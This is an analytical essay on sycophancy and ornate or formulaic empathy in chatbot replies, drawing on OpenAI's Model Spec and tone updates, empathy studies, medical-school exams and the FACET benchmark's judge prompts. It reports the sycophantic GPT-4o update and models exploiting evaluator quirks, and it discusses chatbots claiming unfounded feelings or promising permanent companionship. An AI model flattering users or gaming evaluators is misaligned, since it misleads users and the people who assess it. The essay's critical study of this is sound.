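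Before release, results from automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, but OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy. OpenAI released the model because of the positive user data and later called this decision "the wrong call".

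This episode fits the account of preference training well. A thumbs-up usually records how someone felt about a single reply before they could know whether it had helped them. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes a definition of sycophancy that describes the same mechanism, in which replies "exploit quirks in the human evaluators to look preferable" without being any better. But sycophancy is a different fault from performative empathy, because a short, plain reply can still be sycophantic if it follows the user's opinions very closely. The episode is therefore better evidence about excessive agreement and support than about templates or ornate prose.

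In its first post, OpenAI said it would revise its use of feedback to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It later said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and treat problems of behaviour and personality as reasons to block a release, even when user tests looked good.

### What developers now ask for

Developers still want warm models. Ibrahim and colleagues note that Anthropic builds its models to maintain a "warm relationship" with users. The October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's public document about how its models should behave, calls for "frank, genuine friendliness" and warns against a saccharine tone and "therapy speak" (OpenAI, 2025). It also tells models to avoid "purple prose", hyperbole and clichés that don't make the message clearer.

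These rules cover formulaic phrasing, exaggeration and ornate language. Under the guidance on length, models should generally be succinct, and brief when someone wants to chat, but should give longer answers where a subject needs nuance or sensitivity. A distressed message could reasonably call for either a short or a longer reply.

The Model Spec includes sample replies with short verdicts. In one example, a user asks how two apps agree on a secret key. OpenAI rejects a reply that describes "this intricate mathematical dance" and an "encrypted symphony", calling it romanticised and "performative". The user is not upset, so OpenAI is objecting to the ornate language itself. In another example, a user is dreading Monday. OpenAI rejects as hyperbolic a reply that suggests an "epic breakfast" and hype songs. The approved reply begins "That Sunday evening cloud is real" and suggests planning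 something small to look forward to. The cloud is a metaphor, so OpenAI evidently does not object to all imagery.

Formulaic empathy is harder to avoid, even in OpenAI's own examples. In one, a user whose father died last year feels that their friends are tired of hearing about it. In the approved reply, the assistant says it is sorry for the loss, describes continuing grief as natural, and acknowledges how isolating it is when others expect you to move on. It then suggests a support group, a therapist, a journal or a project in the father's memory, and offers to listen. The reply gives sorrow, validation, paraphrase and advice in an order that fits the basic template found by Gueorguieva and colleagues. The line about other people's expectations does respond to this user, but most of the reply would suit anyone whose parent had died. It is much better than the rejected alternative, which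 tells the user that the friends probably are tired of it, but a model that learned from such examples would still learn the template.

OpenAI also says that its models should not pretend to have feelings. It rejects a reply in which the assistant tells a sad user that it feels down too and blames cosmic rays for flipping its bits. But the model may say it is "rooting for you", and the approved reply to the same user includes "Sorry that you're feeling down". OpenAI seems to accept conventional expressions of sympathy but not claims to an inner life.

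The rules on warmth and purple prose are guidelines, the weakest kind of instruction in the Model Spec. Context alone can override them, as when a user adopts a casual tone. In October 2025, OpenAI added a stricter section on language that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance. It has the highest level of authority, so neither users nor developers can override it. If an OpenAI model had written Qwen's "I will be with you forever", that would have been a more serious breach than the tides and windowsills in the cat elegy.

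### Stated changes and measured changes

OpenAI has since adjusted its models' tone several times, not always in the same direction. In August 2025 it made GPT-5 warmer after some users found it too cold. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates GPT-5 tone to sound warmer after user feedback*, the company said the model would use stock phrases such as "good question" and "great start" more often, though it also said its internal tests showed no rise in flattery. Axios' *OpenAI says ChatGPT is now smarter, warmer* (2025) reported that GPT-5.1, released in November, had a more conversational tone and new optional styles, including "Friendly", "Candid" and "Efficient". OpenAI's release notes list further changes in 2026.

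| Date | Model | Change that OpenAI announced |
|---|---|---|
| 22 January | GPT-5.2 Instant | More conversational, and better at adapting its tone to the context |
| 10 February | GPT-5.2 Instant | More measured and grounded |
| 3 March | GPT-5.3 Instant | Fewer caveats and less "overly declarative phrasing" |
| 16 March | GPT-5.3 Instant | Fewer teasers, such as "You'll never believe…" |
| 28 May | GPT-5.5 Instant | More natural, with fewer very long or bullet-heavy replies |

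The March 3 update dealt most directly with misplaced comfort. In *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), OpenAI admitted that the previous model could sound "cringe", with an overbearing tone and unwarranted assumptions about users' emotions. It said the new model would use fewer phrases like "Stop. Take a breath." That phrase is short and literal, but it is formulaic, and it exaggerates by treating the user as panicked whether or not they are.

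OpenAI illustrated the change with a user who asks why they can't find love in San Francisco. The older model begins, "First of all — you're not broken, and it's not just you." OpenAI calls this unnecessary and unhelpful, and says that the new model goes straight to the answer. But the new reply still reassures the user three times, though less directly. It opens by saying that many smart, attractive people struggle with dating there, usually not because anything is wrong with them. Later it says, "You might not be the problem", and near the end, "Not a personal failure." It also has nine numbered points, up from six. One says that the user tends to want authenticity, emotional connection, respect and depth, which is true of most people looking for love.

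A single example can't show how often the new model does this. A TechRadar journalist gave both models the same five prompts and concluded that the awkwardness had not completely gone (*These 5 prompts really showed how ChatGPT 5.3 still has plenty of 'cringe'*), but that is also a very small sample. OpenAI reported that the new model made between 9.6% and 26.8% fewer factual errors, depending on the test, but published no figures for its tone.

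OpenAI measures how well its models follow the Model Spec as a whole. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, used 596 short test conversations covering 225 specific requirements. An LLM judge, GPT-5 Thinking, scored each reply from 1 to 7 five times, and a median of 6 or 7 counted as following the Spec. GPT-4o passed 72% of the tests, GPT-5 Instant 82% and GPT-5.3 Instant 84%. These totals provide little evidence about purple prose or therapy speak, because they combine style with honesty, safety and obedience to instructions, and each requirement had fewer than three tests on average. Guo and Wolfe call the results "low-resolution" and expected newer models to do somewhat better anyway, because the Spec has changed since OpenAI trained the older ones.

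*SpecEval* (2025), a study by outside researchers, compares developers' written rules with their models' behaviour and reports significant gaps. It gives the sycophantic GPT-4o update as an example of a model doing what its developer's specification prohibited. For formulaic structure, the best available comparison between versions is still the one by Gueorguieva and colleagues, in which Qwen3 fitted the template much less often than Qwen2.5. The posts and the coding method also changed between the two studies, but the figure for Llama hardly changed, so some of the drop probably reflects a real change in how Qwen writes.

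## Why would elaborate style be a fault in an emotional reply?

People find comfort in poems, hymns and condolence cards, so anyone who marks a chatbot's reply down for elaborate style needs a better reason than taste. The five main arguments are that such replies take too much effort to read, draw attention to the writer, hide a lack of understanding, make false claims, and make bad feelings worse. These arguments don't all apply to the same faults. The argument about false claims, for example, applies to "My heart is breaking with yours" but not to "Tonight your house is a held breath", which makes no claim about the writer.

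### Effort

By the standard of relevance theory, a reply should be worth the effort of reading it, and ornament and extra length add effort. A distressed reader has little attention to spare, so a reply that adds effort without adding anything useful serves them badly. The owner reading the cat elegy has to work out that the ship is the cat and the shore is a windowsill, and learns only that the cat is missing.

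The main objection is that metaphors often take no extra effort to read. *The Social Life of Metaphor* (Bowes, 2013), a doctoral thesis in psychology, cites evidence that people read metaphors as quickly as literal sentences when the preceding text has prepared them. Metaphors are also very common, and the Psychonomic Society's *The road to intimacy is faster than a speeding bullet* mentions estimates of up to 50 in every 1,000 words. Someone whose boyfriend has just cancelled a long-planned day out will understand "a balloon deflating" at once.

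But readers need preparation to read this quickly, and a message about a cat and a back door doesn't prepare them for tides and ships. The elegy also brings in a new image every few words. So the argument applies somewhat to piled-up, unfamiliar imagery, but hardly at all to a single ordinary metaphor. It applies equally to fifteen plain steps about microchips and poster design, which also take time to read. A formula such as "your feelings are valid" takes no effort to read but gives the reader almost nothing.

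Effort can also be worthwhile. Some of the theorists Bowes discusses think that working out a metaphor gives the reader a new meaning, or at least some satisfaction. Someone reading a condolence letter a month after a funeral may welcome that, but someone whose cat went missing last night has more urgent things to do.

### Attention

A reply to someone in distress should keep attention on that person. Elaborate language draws attention to itself and therefore to the writer, and it can turn the user's trouble into a chance for the writer to perform.

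Researchers already treat a similar habit as a fault. *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2026) lists "self-oriented responding" among the things a supportive person should avoid. This means shifting the focus away from the other person's experience, as when someone answers the news of a redundancy with the story of their own. "My heart is breaking with yours" comes close to this. The tide and the windowsills don't mention the writer, so the same objection applies to them only if readers notice the style and start thinking about its author.

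Some theory supports that assumption. According to work that Bowes reviews, a metaphor can capture attention in a way that literal language doesn't, and can make the reader wonder what the speaker intended. But these theorists regard this as one of metaphor's strengths. The balloon metaphor draws attention to how suddenly the user's hopes collapsed.

One way to separate the two cases is to delete the image and see what the reply loses. Without the balloon, the reply no longer conveys how sudden the disappointment was, whereas the elegy conveys just as much about this cat and this owner without the tide and the ship. A reader can apply this test to a text, but it doesn't establish where a distressed person's attention goes. This argument depends more on taste than the other four.

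### Masking

Among people, warm and fluent words are some evidence that the speaker has listened, because finding them usually takes thought. But a model can produce them in response to anything. If users still take them as evidence of understanding, they may trust advice that has no basis in their situation. A warm but empty reply is then worse than a curt and empty one, because its emptiness is harder to notice.

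Kumar and colleagues provide some evidence that models' warm words are more uniform than people's. They had four models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8, support a simulated person through one of five troubles, and compared the results with human supporters' conversations. They measured novelty by comparison with the most similar message another supporter had written about the same trouble, with 0 meaning an identical match. The models' replies scored high for empathy but averaged only 0.18 to 0.20 for novelty, while randomly chosen human conversations averaged 0.44. This doesn't prove that the models ignored what they read, since good replies to the same trouble should have something in common. The highest-scoring tenth of human conversations were also less novel than the rest, at 0.35 to 0.38.

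Users may not see through the warmth of an unhelpful reply, because a request for comfort rarely has an answer they can check. The owner of the missing cat can't tell that the first reply left out where indoor cats usually hide, because the owner doesn't know that either. Users evidently do notice that a system sounds more helpful than it is when the failure is obvious, such as an unanswered question. Branch and Covaci cite a study of a vaccination chatbot whose supportive phrasing backfired when the chatbot often failed to answer people's questions.

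The most vulnerable users may also be the least able to see through a chatbot's warmth. In one of Branch and Covaci's invented examples, a user tells a chatbot that it sounds like their daughter and asks it to come and sit with them. In the warm version, the chatbot explains that it is not the daughter and cannot come, then offers to "stay here" while the user calls someone. Branch and Covaci worry that a person with cognitive impairment may "hear the warmth and lose the correction". They suggest a plain, procedural style by default for such users.

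Formulaic replies, such as "I understand how you feel", can mask a lack of understanding as much as ornate ones can. A blunt reply can also hide a misreading if it sounds confident enough. The masking argument is therefore a reason for checking whether a warm reply contains anything specific, not for penalising warmth when it does.

### Honesty

Some replies claim a feeling, such as "I feel your pain", or offer an act, such as a hug. A chatbot cannot hug anyone, and its developer has no grounds for claiming that it feels a user's pain. Including such sentences is a fault because it is wrong to tell a vulnerable person something false or unfounded, even if it comforts them.

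Defenders of these sentences can argue that such phrases are conventions. People say "I'm sorry to hear that" to strangers without feeling much, and friends text "sending you a hug" without hugging anyone, yet nobody accuses them of lying. If empathic language is a courtesy rather than a report on the speaker's emotions, a chatbot that uses it is no more dishonest than a person who does.

The study by Kumar and colleagues is the best evidence for this defence. In it, 968 people in the United States first filled in two questionnaires about how empathic they were. Each person then tried to support an AI partner in three text conversations of about four minutes each. GPT-4o played someone who had lost a job, missed a promotion, felt undervalued at work, had a parent with cancer or had lost a parent. An LLM judge scored the 2,904 conversations on six behaviours. It added points for encouraging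 the partner to say more, validating feelings and showing understanding, and subtracted points for unsolicited advice, self-oriented replies and dismissing feelings.

People's self-reported empathy explained between 0% and 0.4% of the variation in their scores, and their opinions of their own performance were little better as a guide. After their conversations, 87% said they had shown understanding "quite a bit" or "very much", but the judge rated only 9% as having done so effectively. The scores did predict other people's judgments. When 150 raters compared pairs of conversations, they chose the higher-scoring one 73% of the time if the gap was five points and 93% if it was ten.

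Participants could also learn the wording quickly. Among those who received feedback from an AI coach, 21.6% improved by more than measurement error would explain, compared with 2.9% of those who received none. They presumably hadn't become more caring in twenty minutes. Kumar and colleagues say that their results fit a "performative account" of empathy, in which comforting someone means using phrases and moves that people in a culture recognise as caring. ("Performative" here means learned and carried out, with no suggestion that the words are empty.)

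These results undermine the idea that skilful empathic wording reveals strong feeling. They have less bearing on whether a particular statement is honest. Someone may sincerely write a clumsy "I'm really sorry" and get a low score. The complaint about a chatbot's "I feel your pain" is that it is unfounded, however well phrased. Kumar and colleagues call "sincere intent" the remaining ingredient once a person has learned how to express empathy.

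The design may also have weakened the link between feeling and expression. The partner was software playing a part, so there was no real suffering to respond to. The questionnaires asked about people's general disposition, not what they felt during a conversation. The judge also subtracted points for unsolicited advice, so a caring person whose instinct is to solve the problem would have scored badly. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that such advice often comes from a sincere wish to help.

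Earlier experiments suggest that users often don't hear these sentences as courtesies when the speaker is a chatbot. Seitz (2024), in *Artificial empathy in healthcare chatbots*, asked 355 people to imagine having chest pain and describe it to a scripted chatbot. One version made no empathic remarks. The others made three or four each, either claiming to empathise, expressing sympathy or offering help. A second experiment (345 people) gave the chatbot a name, Jan, and a photograph of a doctor. In a third, 361 people watched a video of almost the same text conversation, but believed that a human physician was writing.

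| Typical remark | Warmth of chatbot | Authenticity of chatbot | Authenticity of "Jan" | Authenticity of physician |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.22 | 5.45 | 4.97 | 5.08 |
| "I can empathize well with your situation now" | 4.91 | 4.42 | 4.19 | 5.20 |
| "I feel sorry for you" | 4.94 | 4.55 | 4.22 | 4.96 |
| "I will give my best to help you" | 4.78 | 4.90 | 4.82 | 5.02 |

All three kinds of remark made the chatbot seem warmer. But claims to empathise or feel sorry also made it seem about a point less authentic, while offers of help cost it half as much in the first experiment and had no reliable effect in the second. None of the remarks made the physician seem less authentic. For the chatbot, the gain in warmth and the loss in authenticity roughly cancelled out, so people trusted the empathic versions no more than the plain one. (The physician's remarks did not produce a reliable overall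 gain in trust either.)

Seitz found that people judged the same words differently when they came from a machine, which weakens the comparison with a polite receptionist. But the results also suggest that many users aren't deceived, which makes the falsehood less harmful. Seitz's chatbots used fixed lines, and hearing "I feel sorry for you" three times in a short medical questionnaire might seem fake whoever wrote it. Current models can refer to what the user said, which might make the same sentiment more believable.

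In later work, Branch and Covaci describe mixed findings, including research in which a chatbot's expressions of care improved people's attitudes, depending on the topic and the speaker. They conclude that an empathic style is appropriate when the system can meet the obligations that the style implies. This seems a better test than asking whether every sentence is literally true. "I'm sorry to hear that" creates hardly any expectations, while Qwen's "I will be with you forever" creates one that the user might act on. The honesty argument is strongest against promises like that one, weaker against conventional sympathy, and irrelevant to most imagery.

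### A precedent from medical schools

Medical schools have long given students marks for showing empathy, and their experience is relevant to both formulaic and sincere expressions of it. Many use an objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), in which students move between short stations, seeing a real or simulated patient at each. *Empathy, Introversion and the OSCE*, a second-year student's account, describes an exam with twelve ten-minute stations. The school expected students to notice signs of suffering and show empathy in their replies.

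Laughey, Brown and Finn interviewed 19 physician associate students at two UK medical schools for *‘I’m sorry to hear that’* (2020). The students said they felt pushed to make sympathetic remarks they didn't mean. One had received negative feedback in a practice exam for showing no empathy in a situation where they wouldn't normally have shown any. Others said "I'm sorry to hear that" to "tick the box". Laughey and colleagues called the resulting discomfort "empathic dissonance". The students preferred to show empathy by listening, through body language, or by finding the right treatment.

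Laughey, Atkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Empathy in Medical Education*, heard similar complaints from 13 senior medical students and nine tutors. One student described inserting "oh that must be really hard?" into exams. The habit can also spread to ordinary conversation. In *Being kind in unkind spaces*, a first-year student called Blake recalls telling a friend who had failed to get a breakfast sandwich, "I'm really sorry about how that happened." Blake called this his "doctor voice", and it is as out of place as ChatGPT's "Stop. Take a breath."

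One of the physician associate students told a story that tests the honesty argument well. A patient was in tears over a cat, and the student couldn't identify with this but was impressed by how well the professional seemed to understand. After the patient left, the professional laughed, and the student concluded that it had been "false empathy". The patient may have gone home comforted, and a rating of perceived empathy would have been high. People who still think something was wrong accept that sincerity matters apart from its effects, so they have a reason to care about it in chatbots too.

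These studies record what students and tutors think but don't establish that patients were worse off. In the 2020 paper, Laughey and colleagues note that very little research has examined the effects of hollow empathic statements, although simulated patients in earlier interviews said that insincerity was easy to detect. It is also unclear whether the exams measured what they were supposed to. Harada, Hirayama and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the empathy of medical students during medical interview training in Japan*, wrote that no study had yet examined the validity of the methods for evaluating empathy in OSCEs.

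The comparison with chatbots is also limited because empathic dissonance is a feeling that students reported, and it can't simply be attributed to a model. The incentive does carry over. If markers reward a sympathetic phrase, both students and models will produce it, whether or not it fits. But the students complained about short stock phrases, so the precedent has little to do with metaphor or purple prose.

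But teaching people to express empathy need not make them formulaic. In Kumar and colleagues' experiment, people who received AI coaching copied one of the coach's recommended phrases in full in only 1.3% of their next conversations. The basic template that Gueorguieva and colleagues found in most model replies appeared in 13.0% of participants' conversations before coaching, and in 13.9% and 12.6% of their first and second conversations afterwards. The coach commented on what each person had written, and nobody's grade depended on the result. The damage in medical schools may therefore come from requiring an empathic statement at every opportunity. Laughey and colleagues recommend that examiners stop assessing empathy at every station, and a chatbot evaluation could likewise avoid demanding sympathy in every reply.

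### Escalation

People judge how bad their situation is partly from how others react to it. If a reply meant to comfort someone describes their situation in more dramatic terms than they used, they may come to see it as worse and feel more distressed. The cat's owner, for example, might read the elegy and wonder whether lost cats are less likely to return than they had thought.

There is little direct evidence that elaborate style is a fault in an emotional reply. Bowes notes that psychologists commonly change people's moods in experiments by having them read happy or sad stories, so text alone can affect feeling. Bowes also had 40 students read short scenes about two friends, each ending with one friend commenting on events either metaphorically or literally. The students rated the characters' experience as slightly more intense when the comment was a metaphor (3.80 against 3.63 out of 5).

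That difference may be due to the particular sentences. Bowes had asked 24 other people to rate the comments on their own, and they gave the metaphors 3.24 for emotional intensity and the literal comments 3.02. Bowes treated the two sets as matched, but this gap is larger than the one in the experiment. The students were also no more likely to relate to the speaker after a metaphor. So the experiment is weak evidence that metaphors make an experience look more intense to an onlooker, and no evidence that they intensify the feelings of the person having it.

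Restraint can also do harm. Someone whose child has died may find "this must be a difficult time" insulting, and Kumar and colleagues count dismissing emotions as a separate fault. This is consistent with the escalation argument, which is against disproportion rather than strong words. One student Laughey and colleagues interviewed described trying to keep their tone "where the patient's is". By that standard, "I am absolutely devastated for you" is wrong for the worried cat owner but might suit the bereaved parent if a friend said it.

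### Shared and imposed metaphors

There is also a case for using metaphor. The philosopher Ted Cohen argued that a metaphor brings its maker and the person who appreciates it closer together, and psychologists have since tested versions of this idea. In a 2007 study by Horton, readers thought two characters were closer if one of them used a metaphor. Bowes extended that study, and in the experiment with 40 students, friends likewise seemed closer when one spoke metaphorically (3.70 against 3.56 out of 5).

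Other experiments link metaphor to recognising emotions. Bowes asked 69 students to invent a context for either metaphorical or literal sentences, then to identify emotions from photographs of eyes. The metaphor group averaged 27.7 out of 36 and the literal group 25.8, a difference that was only just statistically significant. In a further experiment, just reading metaphors also led to higher scores than reading literal sentences. *On the Interpersonal Function of Metaphor Use* reports two diary studies with 225 participants, who used more metaphors on days when they felt more empathy and took other people's perspectives more. The diaries can't show which caused the other.

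These findings aren't evidence for elegiac replies from a chatbot, because the metaphors in the experiments were mostly short and familiar. In an example from Boing Boing's *Study* (2015), which describes later research by Bowes and Albert Katz, one man warns another to "watch your back around him" instead of "be careful what you say to him". The benefits were also narrower than the word "intimacy" suggests. Bowes's students thought the friends were closer after a metaphor, but not that the listener felt more empathy for the speaker (2.95 in both conditions). Writing about metaphors didn't make people more willing to talk about their own anger or happiness either.

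These studies also didn't test how people in distress respond to a stranger's metaphor for their trouble. In the scenes, one friend used a metaphor with another, and an outsider judged how close they were. In the diaries, people reported on their own use of metaphor. Even if a chatbot's metaphor did create a sense of closeness, the benefit would be doubtful, because the user might infer a relationship that doesn't exist.

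The case for metaphor is stronger when both people use the image to find something out. If a client says their marriage is like a house with the heating off, the therapist can ask which rooms are coldest, and the client can answer or say that the image isn't quite right. A chatbot can do the same with an image the user has offered. If the owner of the missing cat had written that the house seemed to be holding its breath, a reply that mentioned the held breath would at least be evidence that the chatbot had read the message.

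## How do evaluations penalise elaborate or formulaic empathy?

Evaluators can deduct credit for length, truncate long replies before a judge reads them, or tell the judge which habits to mark down. They can also estimate how much a habit helps a model win and remove that advantage from the ranking. Each method catches only some of the four faults.

FACET, the test set by Lv and colleagues, penalises formulaic wording, excess length and exaggerated feeling. EQ-Bench 3, a test of emotional intelligence that the developer Samuel Paech released in 2025, mostly limits the advantage of longer replies. *POLARIS* (Rajendhran, Russell and colleagues, 2026) penalises overwrought language, but in stories. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a ranking of chatbots that adjusts users' preferences to account for length and formatting.

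| Evaluation | Material | Formulaic wording | Excess length | Exaggerated feeling | Ornate language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FACET | Replies to people in difficulty | Penalty in three of five prompts | Penalty from 300 words | Penalty in two of five prompts | No mention |
| EQ-Bench 3 | Role-plays and analysis of conflicts | Indirect, through a criterion for tailoring | Truncation in pairwise comparisons | No criterion | No criterion |
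| POLARIS | Stories | Penalty | Penalty for missing the requested length | No separate criterion | Penalty |
| SEAL Showdown | Everyday chatbot use | No adjustment | Adjustment | No adjustment | No adjustment |

Neither FACET nor EQ-Bench 3 lists ornate language as a fault, so their judges would need another reason to mark the cat elegy down.

### FACET's judge prompts

Of FACET's 480 items, 300 have a correct answer, such as the emotion behind a sarcastic remark. In the other 180, a model replies to someone in difficulty. Every item is available in Chinese and English. A panel of psychologists and psychotherapists had language models draft the items, then revised and filtered them.

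The LLM judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reads two models' replies to the same message and picks the better one on each of five skills, using a separate prompt for each. It judges whether the tone suits the user's state (emotion matching) and whether the user would feel understood (empathetic understanding). It also judges whether the reply helps the user explore a feeling (emotion deepening), offers suitable ways to cope (emotion regulation), and sounds like something a person would say in daily life (expression naturalness).

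Lv and colleagues' prompt for empathetic understanding covers validation, perspective-taking, emotional resonance and personalisation, and ranks three grades of reply for each. For resonance, "natural empathy" ranks highest and "forced expression" lowest. For personalisation, templated replies rank lowest. The judge should also mark down "overly dramatic" language and universal phrases such as "I understand how you feel".

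By these standards, the all-purpose condolence about the cat would score poorly on personalisation. The elegy's "My heart is breaking with yours" is overly dramatic, though a lenient judge might give the elegy some credit for mentioning the three years.

FACET's prompt isn't entirely consistent. Under validation, it gives "I completely understand how you feel" as an example of acknowledging someone's emotions, but adds that the phrase isn't compulsory and that replies should avoid templates. It also describes emotional resonance as communicating "I feel your pain". FACET penalises exaggerated feeling, but a chatbot that convincingly claims to feel the user's pain will score well on resonance, even though its developer has no grounds for the claim.

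For naturalness, the judge first rejects any reply that is irrelevant, incoherent, badly mistaken about the user's meaning or full of invented information. It then compares replies on seven points:

- **Logic:** the reply follows from what the user wrote.
- **Emotion:** natural expression ranks first and "noticeably exaggerated" expression last.
- **Register:** "fully colloquial" language ranks above "slightly written-language", and "noticeably formulaic" language comes last.
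- **Information:** the reply makes no more than three suggestions and asks no more than two questions.
- **Sentences:** none runs to more than 35 words.
- **Interjections:** they make up no more than 5% of the reply.
- **Punctuation:** the reply doesn't overuse exclamation marks or dashes.

The prompt ends with the length rule and the format for the verdict. It doesn't mention metaphor, description or literary style anywhere.

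The cat elegy stays within all the numerical limits. It has 59 words, no sentence longer than 23 words, and no suggestions or questions. A judge could still mark it down for exaggerated emotion and for sounding written, but those objections wouldn't apply to a calm metaphor in everyday language, such as the deflating balloon.

The sample replies in the prompt suggest that naturalness has little to do with substance. In the example, a user is under heavy pressure at work and feels exhausted every day. The good reply begins "Oh my, that sounds exhausting!" and suggests taking time off. The poor one begins "I completely understand how you feel" and suggests adjusting the user's schedule and taking breaks. The advice is nearly the same, and either reply would suit almost anyone with a tiring job, but the good one sounds more like a friend. A chatbot could therefore score well on naturalness by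 writing templates in a casual voice, and any penalty for the templates would have to come under another skill.

A reply that Lv and colleagues praise as natural has a similar problem. In a Chinese item, a user hides under the blankets while their parents argue about divorce. Gemini 2.5 Pro's reply begins, "Oh my... let me give you a hug, a tight hug", and goes on to imagine how helpless and scared the user must feel alone under the covers. Lv and colleagues compare it to a close friend's instinctive reaction. They call Qwen's reply formulaic because it tells the user that they must be feeling terrible and claims to understand their helplessness and heartache. Gemini's reply is more specific because it mentions the covers, but it also offers a hug that a chatbot can't give, and the naturalness prompt gives the judge no reason to object to that.

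### When FACET rewards an image

The judge can even reward figurative language under another of the five skills, emotion deepening. The prompt for that skill gives an example of a user who feels bad and can't explain why. One reply asks for specific reasons, and the other asks whether the feeling is like "an inner emptiness, or a suffocating pressure". Lv and colleagues tell the judge to prefer the second because it focuses on feelings rather than facts.

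Lv and colleagues also praise a simile in a reply by Doubao, a model from the Chinese company ByteDance, to the wife whose husband forgot their anniversary. Doubao asks whether forcing a smile through dinner was "like something was stuck in your chest". The simile refers to a moment she had described, and because it is a question, she can say that it felt different. GPT-5's reply to the same message briefly validates her feelings, then moves on to communication frameworks and a list of options. They present this reply as the weaker one, even though it is less ornate.

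These examples suggest that FACET does not treat imagery itself as a fault. Its low ratings for some models are evidence about templates, lists, stiffness and length, so they can't support a general rule against metaphor.

### The length rule

The same length rule appears in all five prompts. The judge states the winner's margin on a five-level scale, from slight (+) through moderate (++), significant (+++) and clear (++++) to overwhelming (+++++). It then adjusts the margin for length:

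| Length of reply in English | Effect |
|---|---|
| Under 300 words | None |
| 300 to 480 words | If the reply would have won, its margin falls by one level |
| Over 480 words | The reply wins only if its content is "significantly superior" |

The corresponding limits in Chinese are 500 and 800 characters.

Suppose the judge is comparing emotion regulation in two replies to the cat's owner. Reply A is the 73-word one about searching with a torch. Reply B gives the same advice but adds microchip registers, humane traps and shelter opening hours, and runs to 400 words. The judge thinks B's advice is moderately better and initially gives it B++. At that length, B falls in the middle band and loses one level, so the final verdict is B+. At 500 words, B would need a significant advantage to win, so a moderate one would presumably not be enough.

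The result is less clear if B is 400 words long and only slightly better. The one-level penalty cancels B's single plus, but the prompt forbids ties. Lv and colleagues write elsewhere that a reply in this length band needs a one-level advantage "to maintain parity", which also implies a tie. The prompt doesn't specify how the judge should choose.

B might also lose credit before the length rule applies. The prompt for emotion regulation favours a few precise strategies over many, and the one for naturalness limits the number of suggestions. A long list can therefore lower a reply's score twice, for overload and for word count.

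The deduction depends on the length of the winning reply, not the losing one. A 310-word reply that beats a 900-word one still has its margin reduced by one level. The judge also counts the words itself, so a small miscount near 300 words could change the margin.

The judge then repeats the comparison with the replies in the opposite order, because LLM judges sometimes favour whichever reply comes first. FACET records a result only if the two verdicts agree or can be sensibly combined. This precaution seems worthwhile, since the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the same verdict in both orders only 31% of the time when Rajendhran and colleagues had it compare stories of fairly similar quality. Lv and colleagues don't report how often FACET's verdicts changed.

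Finally, a system called TrueSkill turns the verdicts into ratings. It estimates each model's skill and the uncertainty of that estimate, and updates both after every comparison. In FACET's version, a bigger margin moves the rating further, so the length rule can lower a wordy model's rating even if the model still wins the same comparisons.

### FACET's rankings

Lv and colleagues tested nine models from 2025. The table gives the models' English ratings for three of the five skills, and then their overall ratings in both languages.

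| Model | Understanding | Naturalness | Regulation | Overall, English | Overall, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-k2 | 1261 | 1339 | 1602 | 1263 | 1214 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1168 | 1168 | 1231 | 1164 | 1054 |
| GLM-4.5 | 1164 | 1084 | 1112 | 1150 | 997 |
| Grok-4 | 950 | 1180 | 957 | 1089 | 975 |
| Doubao-seed-1.6 | 989 | 1068 | 962 | 1080 | 1252 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1035 | 1046 | 1063 | 1079 | 994 |
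| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1006 | 1087 | 567 | 1041 | 1088 |
| GPT-5 | 801 | 604 | 1474 | 949 | 825 |
| Qwen3-235B | 692 | 858 | 740 | 891 | 996 |

In English, GPT-5 came second for emotion regulation and last for naturalness, so the judge evidently valued its advice more than the way it wrote. On the questions with correct answers, it got 54% right in English against Kimi-k2's 47%, so its low overall rating doesn't mean that it was worse at recognising emotions. Lv and colleagues blame a "solution-output mode", in which a model recognises the feeling, acknowledges it in standard phrases and then produces structured options.

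The Chinese ratings understate how often GPT-5 beat Doubao. The 427-point gap implies that GPT-5 would win about 8% of the time, but it won 35% of the comparisons that had a winner. The margins may explain this, since a model that wins narrowly and loses heavily can be rated far below an opponent it often beats.

Lv and colleagues also counted each model's stock openings and closings, words and bullet points. They report that models with more templates got lower ratings, and conclude that users see such repetition as a sign of inauthenticity. The ratings can't establish how users react, because they came from an LLM judge that was instructed to mark templates down. The correlation shows that the judge probably followed its instructions.

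### How well the judge matched experts

Before choosing a judge, Lv and colleagues compared seven candidates against 405 labels from three psychological experts, using 75 questions. They measured agreement with kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

| Candidate judge | Deepening | Matching | Understanding | Regulation | Naturalness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
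| GPT-5 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.43 | 0.67 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| Doubao-seed-1.6 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| o3 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.61 |
| Kimi-k2 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.41 | 0.61 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.35 | 0.59 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.62 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.57 |

Every candidate agreed least with the experts on naturalness, the skill most concerned with style. As a rough guide, if the labels were choices between two replies that won equally often, a kappa of 0.33 would mean 67% agreement with the experts, and 0.57 would mean 79%. The same calculation gives 81% to 92% for the other four skills.

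Naturalness may be harder to judge. Lv and colleagues don't report how well the experts agreed with each other, so we can't tell whether another expert would have done better than the judges. The sample was also small, with only fifteen questions per skill if the 75 were spread evenly.

GPT-5 had the highest total, but Lv and colleagues chose Gemini because its weakest result was better than any other model's and its agreement varied least between skills. They call this stability, which here means that Gemini was about equally reliable on all five skills, not that it would give the same verdict on a repeat run.

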